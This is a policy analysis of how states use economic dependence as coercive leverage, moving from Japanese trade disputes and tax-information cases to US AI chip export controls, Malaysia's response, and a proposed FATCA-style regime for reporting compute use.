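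Drezner makes a related argument that a target concedes less if it expects many more conflicts with the sender, because it worries that each concession will weaken its position in the next one. The expectation of future conflict also makes senders keenest to threaten their adversaries. An ally has less to fear from conceding, and may give up more in response to a smaller threat.

Japan is again a good test, because its response to such pressure changed. Schoppa (1999), in *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining*, argues that until about 1990 Japan gave in to American trade pressure more readily than perhaps any other country. Many senior Japanese politicians and officials had begun their careers during the American occupation and still thought of Japan as the junior partner. Japan also had import quotas that broke international trade rules. An accused country could block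 a ruling against it, so it seemed less unreasonable for the United States to enforce the rules itself.

By the mid-1990s the Cold War had ended, a new generation was taking over in Tokyo, and the WTO offered a better way to settle disputes. Japanese officials had also come to distrust American promises, partly because the United States kept returning with further demands. Schoppa argues that economic power had been shifting too gradually to explain Japan's sudden resistance. He supports this with his interviews of Japanese officials and politicians between 1992 and 1998, although by then many of them had good reason to describe their resistance as a matter of principle.

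The turning point was a dispute over cars and car parts that ended in 1995. The United States threatened prohibitive tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, in breach of its WTO commitments. Japan refused to give way, and American negotiators accepted a modest agreement. Elliott and Richardson's statistical model had put the chance of success at 89%, because Japan sold so much more to the United States than it bought. The outcome supports Schoppa's view that dependence only partly explains whether pressure succeeds. But the new WTO rules had given the United States more to lose by imposing the tariffs, so Japan may have judged, correctly, that the threat was a bluff.

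In the earlier inequalities, the fear of another demand raises $q$, the chance that the target will suffer even after it yields. It also raises $c$, because conceding now weakens the target's bargaining power later. A sender can therefore weaken its own threats by making them too often. Elliott and Richardson looked for this effect and found only slight evidence of it. When a country's share of all recent cases rose by ten percentage points, the probability of success fell by about four points, which could easily be due to chance.

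### Threatening firms or their government

A sender also has to choose whom to threaten. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, model a dominant country that can threaten either a small country's firms or its government. The model does not predict which countries the dominant country will target.

Suppose Northland sells software that every firm in Isla uses. Isla's telephone companies also buy equipment from Northland's rival, and Northland wants them to stop. The equipment earns the telephone companies $100 million a year in total if they all use it fully. It becomes less useful to each company as others abandon it, so the total falls to $60 million once any of them cuts back. Losing the software would cost the telephone companies $50 million and Isla's banks $80 million.

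If Northland threatens each telephone company separately, each one ignores the effect of its decision on the others, so Northland only has to outweigh the lower value of the equipment, $60 million. Its threat is worth $50 million, so it can make the companies give up five-sixths of the equipment but not all of it. The $80 million it could take from the banks does not help.

If Northland threatens the government with the loss of all the software, the government considers the whole country. It knows the equipment would be worth $100 million if everyone kept it, so it is harder to persuade. But it also stands to lose $130 million, because the banks' loss now counts. It therefore bans the equipment. In general, if losing the software costs the telephone companies $T$ and the banks $B$, and the equipment is worth $V$ when everyone uses it and $v$ when they don't, Northland can eliminate it by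 threatening firms only if

$$T \ge v,$$

and by threatening the government only if

$$T + B \ge V.$$

Northland's choice also depends on how much it values eliminating the equipment, because in the model it can demand money as well. It could collect $80 million from the banks by threatening firms separately, but a sixth of the equipment would remain. If it threatened the government instead, it could eliminate all the equipment and collect $30 million. The second option is better only if Northland values eliminating all the equipment at more than $300 million.

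Clayton and colleagues conclude that a sender should threaten firms when it already has enough power over the ones it wants to change, or when those firms benefit greatly from one another's choices. It should threaten the government when its own power lies in a different industry, or when the firms' conduct severely harms the sender. They suggest the same reasoning could apply to a bloc such as the EU, whose members a sender could threaten separately or together.

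The model assumes that the target's government does nothing in advance to protect its firms and can order them to do anything. Both assumptions are doubtful, as Swiss courts and parliament showed in the UBS case. The model also leaves out secrecy laws, which can make the government's help necessary however much a firm stands to lose.

Governments prepare for threats, and the 2024 model by Clayton and colleagues examines the consequences. A country can subsidise a domestic alternative to the dominant country's services or discourage its firms from relying on them. China, for example, has built its own system for cross-border payments. But a payment system is more useful when more people use it, so each country that leaves the shared system gives the others more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

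In their example of financial services, every country ends up relying on its own system and is worse off than if nobody had made threats or tried to escape them. The result is deliberately extreme, and the dollar's position suggests the process is slow. Still, a state that keeps exploiting the same dependence gives its targets a reason to reduce it, so one success may make the next harder.

### Six cases compared

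The table scores six cases from earlier sections against the conditions. The scores are judgements, and someone who knows one of these countries better might change a few. The legitimacy scores, following Pelc, depend mainly on whether the sender acted alone when it could have used an agreed procedure.

| Case | Target had much more to lose | Sender could punish and check | Allies inside the target | Narrow, checkable demand | Legitimate threat | Yielding would end the pressure | Result |
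|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Switzerland over UBS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Switzerland yielded |
| United States and foreign governments over FATCA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Most yielded |
| Russia and Cyprus over withholding tax | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Cyprus yielded |
| EU and Switzerland over stock exchanges | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Switzerland refused |
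| United States and Canada over digital tax | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Canada yielded |
| United States and France over digital tax | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | France refused |

Unequal dependence fits the results best. The four targets that yielded all had much more to lose than the sender, and the two that refused did not. Six cases cannot prove that dependence matters most, especially since they were chosen for being well documented. They also provide little evidence about legitimacy, because hardly any of the threats had much of it.

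Canada fits Pelc's findings worst. It faced a unilateral threat and had good reason to expect further demands, so by those findings it should have resisted, or at least held out for a commitment, as France did in 2021. Canada may have yielded because its dependence on the American market outweighed everything else, but that is a weaker explanation for why it asked for so little in return.

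## How access to AI chips and models is already used as leverage

Most countries need advanced AI chips and have no substitute for them. The United States has used its control over the supply to change what foreign governments and companies do. It began with the machines that make chips, then moved on to the chips themselves, and since November 2026 it has also regulated foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

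### Why the United States can withhold chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from a few suppliers. One supplier, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A country cut off from these companies would need many years to build replacements.

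The most important chip factories are outside the United States, so American control depends on the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American export law to a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment, as TSMC does. TSMC may therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to ship a chip from Taiwan to China. American law still covers a foreign-made chip after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

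Losing access to chips does harm more slowly than losing access to dollar payments. A bank that loses access to dollars is in trouble the same day, but a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, and falls behind gradually as they age and competitors install better ones. The threat is therefore most effective against countries that are still building their data centres.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

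In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Without similar controls abroad, American equipment makers stood to lose Chinese orders to the Dutch firm ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, and China would still have got the equipment. The US government therefore pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. That July, Japan began to require licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's second-most-advanced type of machine. It had kept the most advanced type out of China since 2019.

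Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't say exactly what either government was offered or threatened with, but later American rules give a good idea of the alternative to an agreement. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) claimed control over certain foreign lithography machines with any controlled American content, unless the exporting country already controlled them. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) further extended American control over foreign-made equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries.

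A government could therefore keep the right to license its own companies' exports by imposing controls that Washington found acceptable. This means that $q$ in the earlier inequalities, the chance of suffering the penalty after yielding, was low. The Dutch and Japanese controls came before these two rules, so the rules didn't cause them. But the United States had used a similar rule against Huawei in 2020, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could see that it might apply one to their own exporters. Both governments also had security concerns about China, so pressure was probably only part of the reason they agreed.

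### From worldwide caps to separate bargains

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for buying advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy the chips without individual licences, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them.

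Dozens of countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and each had a national cap on the computing power it could import. A company there was exempt from the cap if BIS approved its security arrangements. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), one approved company could have more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for its entire country. The White House also offered to double the cap for any government that aligned its export controls with American ones.

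That offer was an almost pure case of bilateral regulatory leverage, since it gave a government more chips in return for new rules. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from the industry and from American partners and allies. Threatening dozens of countries at once also puts their suppliers' sales at risk, which makes $k$, the cost to the sender, unusually large.

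The new administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time. That same month, the White House announced an agreement with the UAE for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The investment is easy to check, but the announcement was vague about which Emirati rules would change. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, an Emirati AI company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

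The UAE agreement relied on an inducement more than a threat. The UAE wanted more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed and had plenty of money to offer in return. Most countries the rule would have capped can't offer as much. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and the cloud service that used it.

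In early 2026 officials returned to a general rule by drafting a tiered worldwide licence, but they withdrew it in March. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had moved some chip sales to China itself to case-by-case review. These changes gave other governments reason to be unsure what American policy was.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

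A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can still rent one in another country and use it over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Many of their new data centres served Chinese customers. This appeared to be legal, because BIS had advised that renting computing capacity to a customer is not an export.

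In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that was meant to stop this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives "significant" computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

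"Significant" here means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

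The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 chips from TechCrunch. Leading AI developers train their models on far more.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That comes to 7.9 million TPP, so the new control does not apply. If the company rents another 300, the total reaches 12.7 million, and the centre needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites that share work over a network would not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

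WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", because the Diffusion Rule would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is loose, because the Diffusion Rule's limit of 26.9 million TPP applied to what one recipient could import in a year, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use.

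Data centres that use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is much harder to verify than how many there are.

### What suppliers and data centres must find out

Before shipping chips, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and WilmerHale interpret the rule the same way. National Law Review describes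 a failure to provide the information more mildly, as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, the data centre is unlikely to get its chips until it provides the information.

The presumption serves the same purpose as FATCA's withholding tax, because it puts those who don't answer at a disadvantage without requiring proof of wrongdoing. But a data centre gives its answers to a company that wants to sell it chips, not to a tax authority as a bank does under FATCA. The supplier therefore has some reason to accept a weak answer, although it also risks penalties and must keep records that BIS could inspect.

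The checks extend to customers' customers, so a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company also counts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to information about their customers' customers. Because of confidentiality clauses, some data centres may now need their customers' consent to disclose it, as Swiss banks needed their clients' consent to disclose an account.

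The control also covers chips a data centre already has. If the centre starts renting them to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

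Data centres have less time to prepare than Switzerland had before the EU's stock-exchange penalty, because the rule took effect immediately and exempted only shipments already in transit. A centre could use the 90 days to replace its Chinese customers, but that is what the United States wants. A centre that already has enough chips could ignore the deadline for a while, since the stated penalty mostly affects future purchases.

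### Five countries under closer watch

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions between pre-approved companies. The rule's official summary names only the other five countries.

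When a company in one of the five applies, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Malaysian data centre's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on Malaysian law. This gives local companies a reason to lobby their government for the rules Washington wants, even if no American official asks for them.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, as long as the supplier reports each sale to BIS by the first working day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. From these reports, the US government will learn how much computing power American companies are installing in the five countries and where, without needing the consent or even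 the knowledge of those countries' governments.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, which have to wait for a licence. That advantage may have made the United States more willing to act, as Hakelberg found with tax havens. It is limited, though, because American companies get no exemption from the separate control on renting to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department makes its most direct threat against governments in the rule's opening summary. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers.

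Other senders in this report mostly made specific demands, such as repealing a tax. "Don't tolerate evasion" is much vaguer, which lets the United States punish governments that comply only on paper. But it also leaves a cooperative government unsure how much enforcement will be enough, and that uncertainty raises $q$.

The rule also makes it harder for a government to escape the controls by encouraging its own companies to design chips and have them made in Taiwan. Factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore controlled. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is based in one of the five countries or in several other groups of countries. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption even in Israel, a close American partner, for designers that BIS has not already approved.

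### Doubts about the law

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access to chips. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS is now claiming at least some of that power anyway. A legal challenge like the one that defeated Trump's emergency tariffs is possible, though a company that needs BIS's approval for its next shipment may hesitate to sue.

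The administration also seems divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence of a split between agencies. If BIS is unenthusiastic about the rule, foreign companies may doubt that it will enforce it strictly.

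BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS now says this rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It says companies that did business this way "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

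The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and the National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. BIS's own guidance was mixed. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, which was well short of a general ban, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In June 2026 it told legitimate operators whose activities otherwise complied with the rules that they did not have to stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

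Swiss bankers had a similar complaint, but the data-centre operators have a stronger one because BIS had told cloud companies that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power.

### Malaysia's disclosure law

Malaysia has more to lose than most of the newly licensed countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 12 November 2026, three days before BIS announced its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they import.

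Malaysia's government also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each data centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 are operating. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Johari later clarified that operators would have to declare only chips under American export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. The trade ministry has already begun gathering information about customers but has no details yet of the operators' Chinese clients.

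It is harder to establish that American pressure caused this, as Simmons and colleagues' test for coercion requires. In 2025 the US Commerce Department drafted restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysian officials promised, under American pressure, to examine chip imports closely. That July, Malaysia began to require a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* presents the permit as a response to American policy.

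The disclosure law fits the test less well. Reuters's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes American scrutiny but not an American demand for such a law. Malaysia also has domestic reasons to collect some of the information. Johari announced at the same time that data centres would have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use.

But if the government wanted only to plan its electricity supply, it would have no reason to leave Chinese chips out of the duty, since they use power too. Johari also said that if American authorities needed confirmation, "they can always check with the government", so he was evidently designing the duty with Washington in mind. American pressure was therefore probably a major cause of the duty, although Malaysia seems to have guessed what would satisfy the United States without being told.

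The 2025 permit may have been meant to prevent American restrictions, but it only delayed them, and sixteen months later Malaysia was on the list of five. The United States could argue that the permit had not solved the problem, since Johari himself said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The permit also covered only the movement of chips, so it did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in Malaysia.

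Malaysia became more cooperative within days of the new rule. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Its Singaporean parent, Megaspeed, said it took its obligations under American export controls "extremely seriously". On 18 November Johari said data centres should comply with the American rule. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that by 24 November the government was preparing to warn data centre operators about companies on American blacklists, after the United States had targeted entities in Malaysia. Johari has since said that agencies are checking Speedmatrix, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

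The table sets out what companies have to disclose under the American rule and what Malaysia plans to add.

| Who provides the information | Who receives it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre | Its chip supplier | Its checks on who owns and controls its customers | The supplier wants to make the sale |
| Supplier to an American company in the five countries | BIS, every month | Buyers, parent companies, destination, chips and TPP | It does not describe what the chips are used for |
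| Supplier to a data centre that qualifies for the recommender exemption | BIS | The exempt arrangement | The use could change later |
| Malaysian data centre (planned) | Malaysian government | Electricity use and imports of American-controlled GPUs | Nobody has said how officials will check it |

Operators could easily end up complying with Malaysia's plan only on paper. Electricity use may reveal a large mismatch between the chips a centre has imported and the chips it is running, but Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or officials will inspect sites. An operator that rents out only the building, power and cooling may also not know who ultimately uses its tenants' machines.

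The arrangement Johari described also resembles the exchange of tax information on request. American officials could ask about a particular data centre but would not automatically receive records for all data centres.

### Withdrawing a model

A state can also withhold access to AI models. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. BIS abolished the licence requirement in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

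But developers usually keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can cut off access without having to take anything back. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw two of its models worldwide, including from customers in allied countries.

Cutting off a model is much faster than waiting for a country's chips to become obsolete, but it may do less harm, because many customers can switch to another developer's model or run one whose weights are public. Withdrawing a model worldwide is a poor way to change a particular government's rules. If a country loses access whether or not it cooperates, $p$ and $q$ are equal, and the threat gives it no reason to yield. To use models as leverage, the United States would have to let developers keep serving the countries that comply. Allies that have already lost a model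 without being accused of anything may not trust a promise of continued access, and they have more reason to pay for models they can run themselves.

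## A compute-reporting regime modelled on tax information exchange, and where the model fails

The American rule of November 2026 collects information about compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, mainly so that the United States can limit who uses it. The goal of a regime modelled on tax information exchange would be disclosure itself. Data-centre operators would regularly tell governments which customers use large amounts of compute. This could work fairly well in countries that rent compute to foreigners, much as Switzerland sold them bank secrecy. It would be much harder to apply to companies that own their chips, and to governments that want to keep those companies' plans secret.

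### Four proposals

Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS from March 2023 to January 2025, argues in *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics* (2025) that the United States should help write international AI rules instead of leaving them to others. He says American engagement on FATCA got dozens of countries to share account data and led to the Common Reporting Standard. He contrasts this with Pillar One and Pillar Two, where he says deadlock in Washington weakened American influence and other governments began to impose their own taxes on American technology companies.

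Werfel doesn't propose compute reporting, and he doesn't mention FATCA's 30% withholding tax. Many governments signed FATCA agreements because their banks would otherwise have had to pay that tax, so leaving it out makes FATCA look like a success of diplomacy alone. Similar results for AI would require an equivalent of the tax as well as negotiations.

Shlomit Wagman prefers the model of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. She used to chair its risk group. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) rejects nuclear arms control as a model because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that, like banking, already spans the world. Under her plan, governments would agree on broad norms, and panels of public and private experts would judge companies and states by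 real-world outcomes. Those that complied would gain market access, and the rest would face rising costs. She calls an understanding between the United States and China "essential, but not sufficient" and wants a coalition such as the G20 to back the rules.

FATF members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws. FATF also publishes a list of jurisdictions with weak safeguards, and members' banks then treat customers from those places with more suspicion. The penalty therefore comes from many countries at once. Wagman's article proposes an institution but doesn't specify what AI companies would have to report.

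*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. Imposing these restrictions could itself be a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks a treaty normally takes political effort. With this condition, sparing it would take the effort instead, because a member that did so would risk its own certification.

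The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer inspecting a car can't easily tell which country's AI helped to design it. The export ban looks more practical because chips are physical objects from a few manufacturers. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that if one key market left, others might follow until little of the agreement remained.

Their closest model is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and American regulators can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. The ban is imposed by one state, but it enforces an international standard. If Pelc is right that governments resist unilateral threats more than agreed procedures, a compute rule based on a shared standard should meet less resistance than one written in Washington.

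*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed plan for reporting. It proposes that the US government require companies that rent out compute to establish who their customers are, as banks do through "know your customer" checks. Providers would identify customers above a threshold, keep records and report any that matched a "high-risk" profile.

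Egan and Heim's scheme could start in the United States alone, because it begins with American law and companies. Wagman's plan needs many countries, and so does certification, although Trager and colleagues would let a small group start it. Egan and Heim also want other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers who value privacy might otherwise leave American providers. They would try diplomacy first, but they suggest that the United States could ultimately enforce the scheme by threatening to withhold American chips, which is the closest any of the four proposals comes to FATCA.

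### A FATCA for data centres

These proposals can be combined into a fairly close copy of FATCA. Suppose Northland, the invented large country, controls the supply of AI chips, and Isla has data centres that depend on them. Northland passes a law requiring every foreign data-centre operator above a certain size to register. It publishes the list of registered operators, and a supplier must look up an operator before shipping chips to it, as an American payer looks up a bank under FATCA.

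A registered operator then identifies its large customers. Egan and Heim suggest checks that would suit this step, including proof that the customer exists as a company, its directors, anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, a general description of what it wants the compute for, and details of anyone it re-rents the chips to. FATCA covers only American account holders and owners, but Northland would have to ask about customers of every nationality, including Isla's own companies, because a dangerous model could come from any of them.

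For each customer above a threshold, the operator reports the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours used. Cloud providers already have these figures because they bill by the hour, and can report them without looking at the customer's data or code. Under an agreement like FATCA's Model 1, the reports would go to Isla's regulator, which would pass them to Northland, so Isla's confidentiality rules would not block the reporting.

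Northland denies new chips to operators that don't register. It also forbids registered operators to resell chips to unregistered ones, much as FATCA makes complying banks withhold tax from payments to banks that don't comply.

### What a threshold catches

The American threshold for renting compute to Chinese companies is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100 chips. Dividing by 16 bits per operation gives 750,000 trillion, or $7.5 \times 10^{17}$, operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time idle until data arrives. If they average 40% of their maximum speed, a cluster at the threshold performs $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second.

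The European Union's AI Act uses a different measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. A cluster at the American threshold would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 386 days, to get there.

The American threshold measures how fast a customer can compute, while the European one measures how much computing was used to train a model. The table compares clusters of different sizes, again assuming they run at 40% of maximum speed. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips.

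| H100 chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to reach $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 758 (the American threshold) | 39 days | 386 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

The two licensing thresholds that Trager and colleagues suggest, one based on a data centre's number of chips and the other on the operations used to train a model, are poorly matched. A data centre with 900 H100s would need no licence, yet a customer could train a model above $10^{24}$ operations there in about a month. The developer would still need a licence, but the data centre would have no duty to notice the training run. Trager and colleagues mention a possible remedy: defining data centres by total computing speed instead of number of chips.

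The bottom row of the table shows why annual reports like FATCA's would come too late for training runs. A tax authority that learns about an account a year late can still collect the tax with interest, but nobody can undo a training run, and the developer may have copied or released the model by the time the report arrives. Northland would need notice before the run began. Egan and Heim think providers could give it, because customers who want thousands of scarce chips usually have to negotiate for them in advance. Egan and Heim also suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold for customers whose use grows gradually.

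The number of operations a cluster performs also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, although its TPP is the same for both. If a developer could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% utilization, the 758-chip cluster would reach $10^{25}$ operations in 193 days instead of 386. Operators should therefore report chips and hours, and the regulator should convert these into operations.

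### Splitting work and improving algorithms

Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated data centres. Each rental is below the American threshold, but together the chips could reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 104 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. They would probably be less efficient, because training needs very fast connections between chips. At half the efficiency, the run would still take only about seven months.

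Because the November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers. An operator can separate its own compute openly, but it can't see what its customer rents from a competitor.

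American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across days and accounts until Congress made that a crime. Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information to catch projects similarly split between providers. Competition law might restrict this, although a technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

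A FATCA-style regulator could add up the reports itself, but only if operators reported customers well below the total that concerned it. If the concern is $10^{25}$ operations, Northland might ask for reports from $10^{24}$ a year. Anyone who kept about 80 H100s busy all year would pass that level, including many companies that run a chatbot but don't train models. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. That seems less likely now that companies use so much compute to run models. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, and Egan and Heim hope to avoid a similar burden by covering very few customers.

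Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. If they halve the operations needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that once took $10^{25}$ operations will take $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ after two years, and the 758-chip cluster can train it in 96 days. Egan and Heim would therefore review the threshold regularly, and might raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

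FATCA's $50,000 exemption needs little adjustment except for inflation, but a compute threshold would need revising. If Northland wrote the threshold into its agreement with Isla, each revision would mean another negotiation. Northland would do better to get Isla to accept a procedure for changing the number. The American threshold may also change, since BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster urges companies to consider commenting on the threshold.

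### How close the analogy is

| | Tax reporting | Compute reporting | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the facts | Banks | Cloud providers, and developers with their own chips | Compare reports with chip sales and inspect sites |
| What they report | Balances and payments | Chips and hours | A common formula for converting them to operations |
| Scaling the penalty | A fixed percentage of each payment | Fewer chips, or slower delivery | Licences that allow replacement but not expansion |
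| When the penalty takes effect | At the next payment | When the operator needs new chips | Use cloud services as well as chips |
| Who benefits from secrecy | Foreign clients and the banks that serve them | Also developers and their own governments | Report less detail, to the home regulator |
| What follows from a report | A state taxes its own taxpayers | A state may want to stop a foreign project | Agree on licensing rules in advance |
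| Why a customer is reportable | Citizenship or tax residence | Possible danger | Test the models as well |

#### Who would report, and on what

Banks and cloud providers already have the basic facts they would report, because a bank needs to know an account's balance to run it and a cloud provider needs to know how many chips a customer used to send a bill. But having the information doesn't guarantee that they will report it. The American law on reporting large cash transactions applied from 1972, but regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Northland would likewise need somebody willing to fine operators in Isla.

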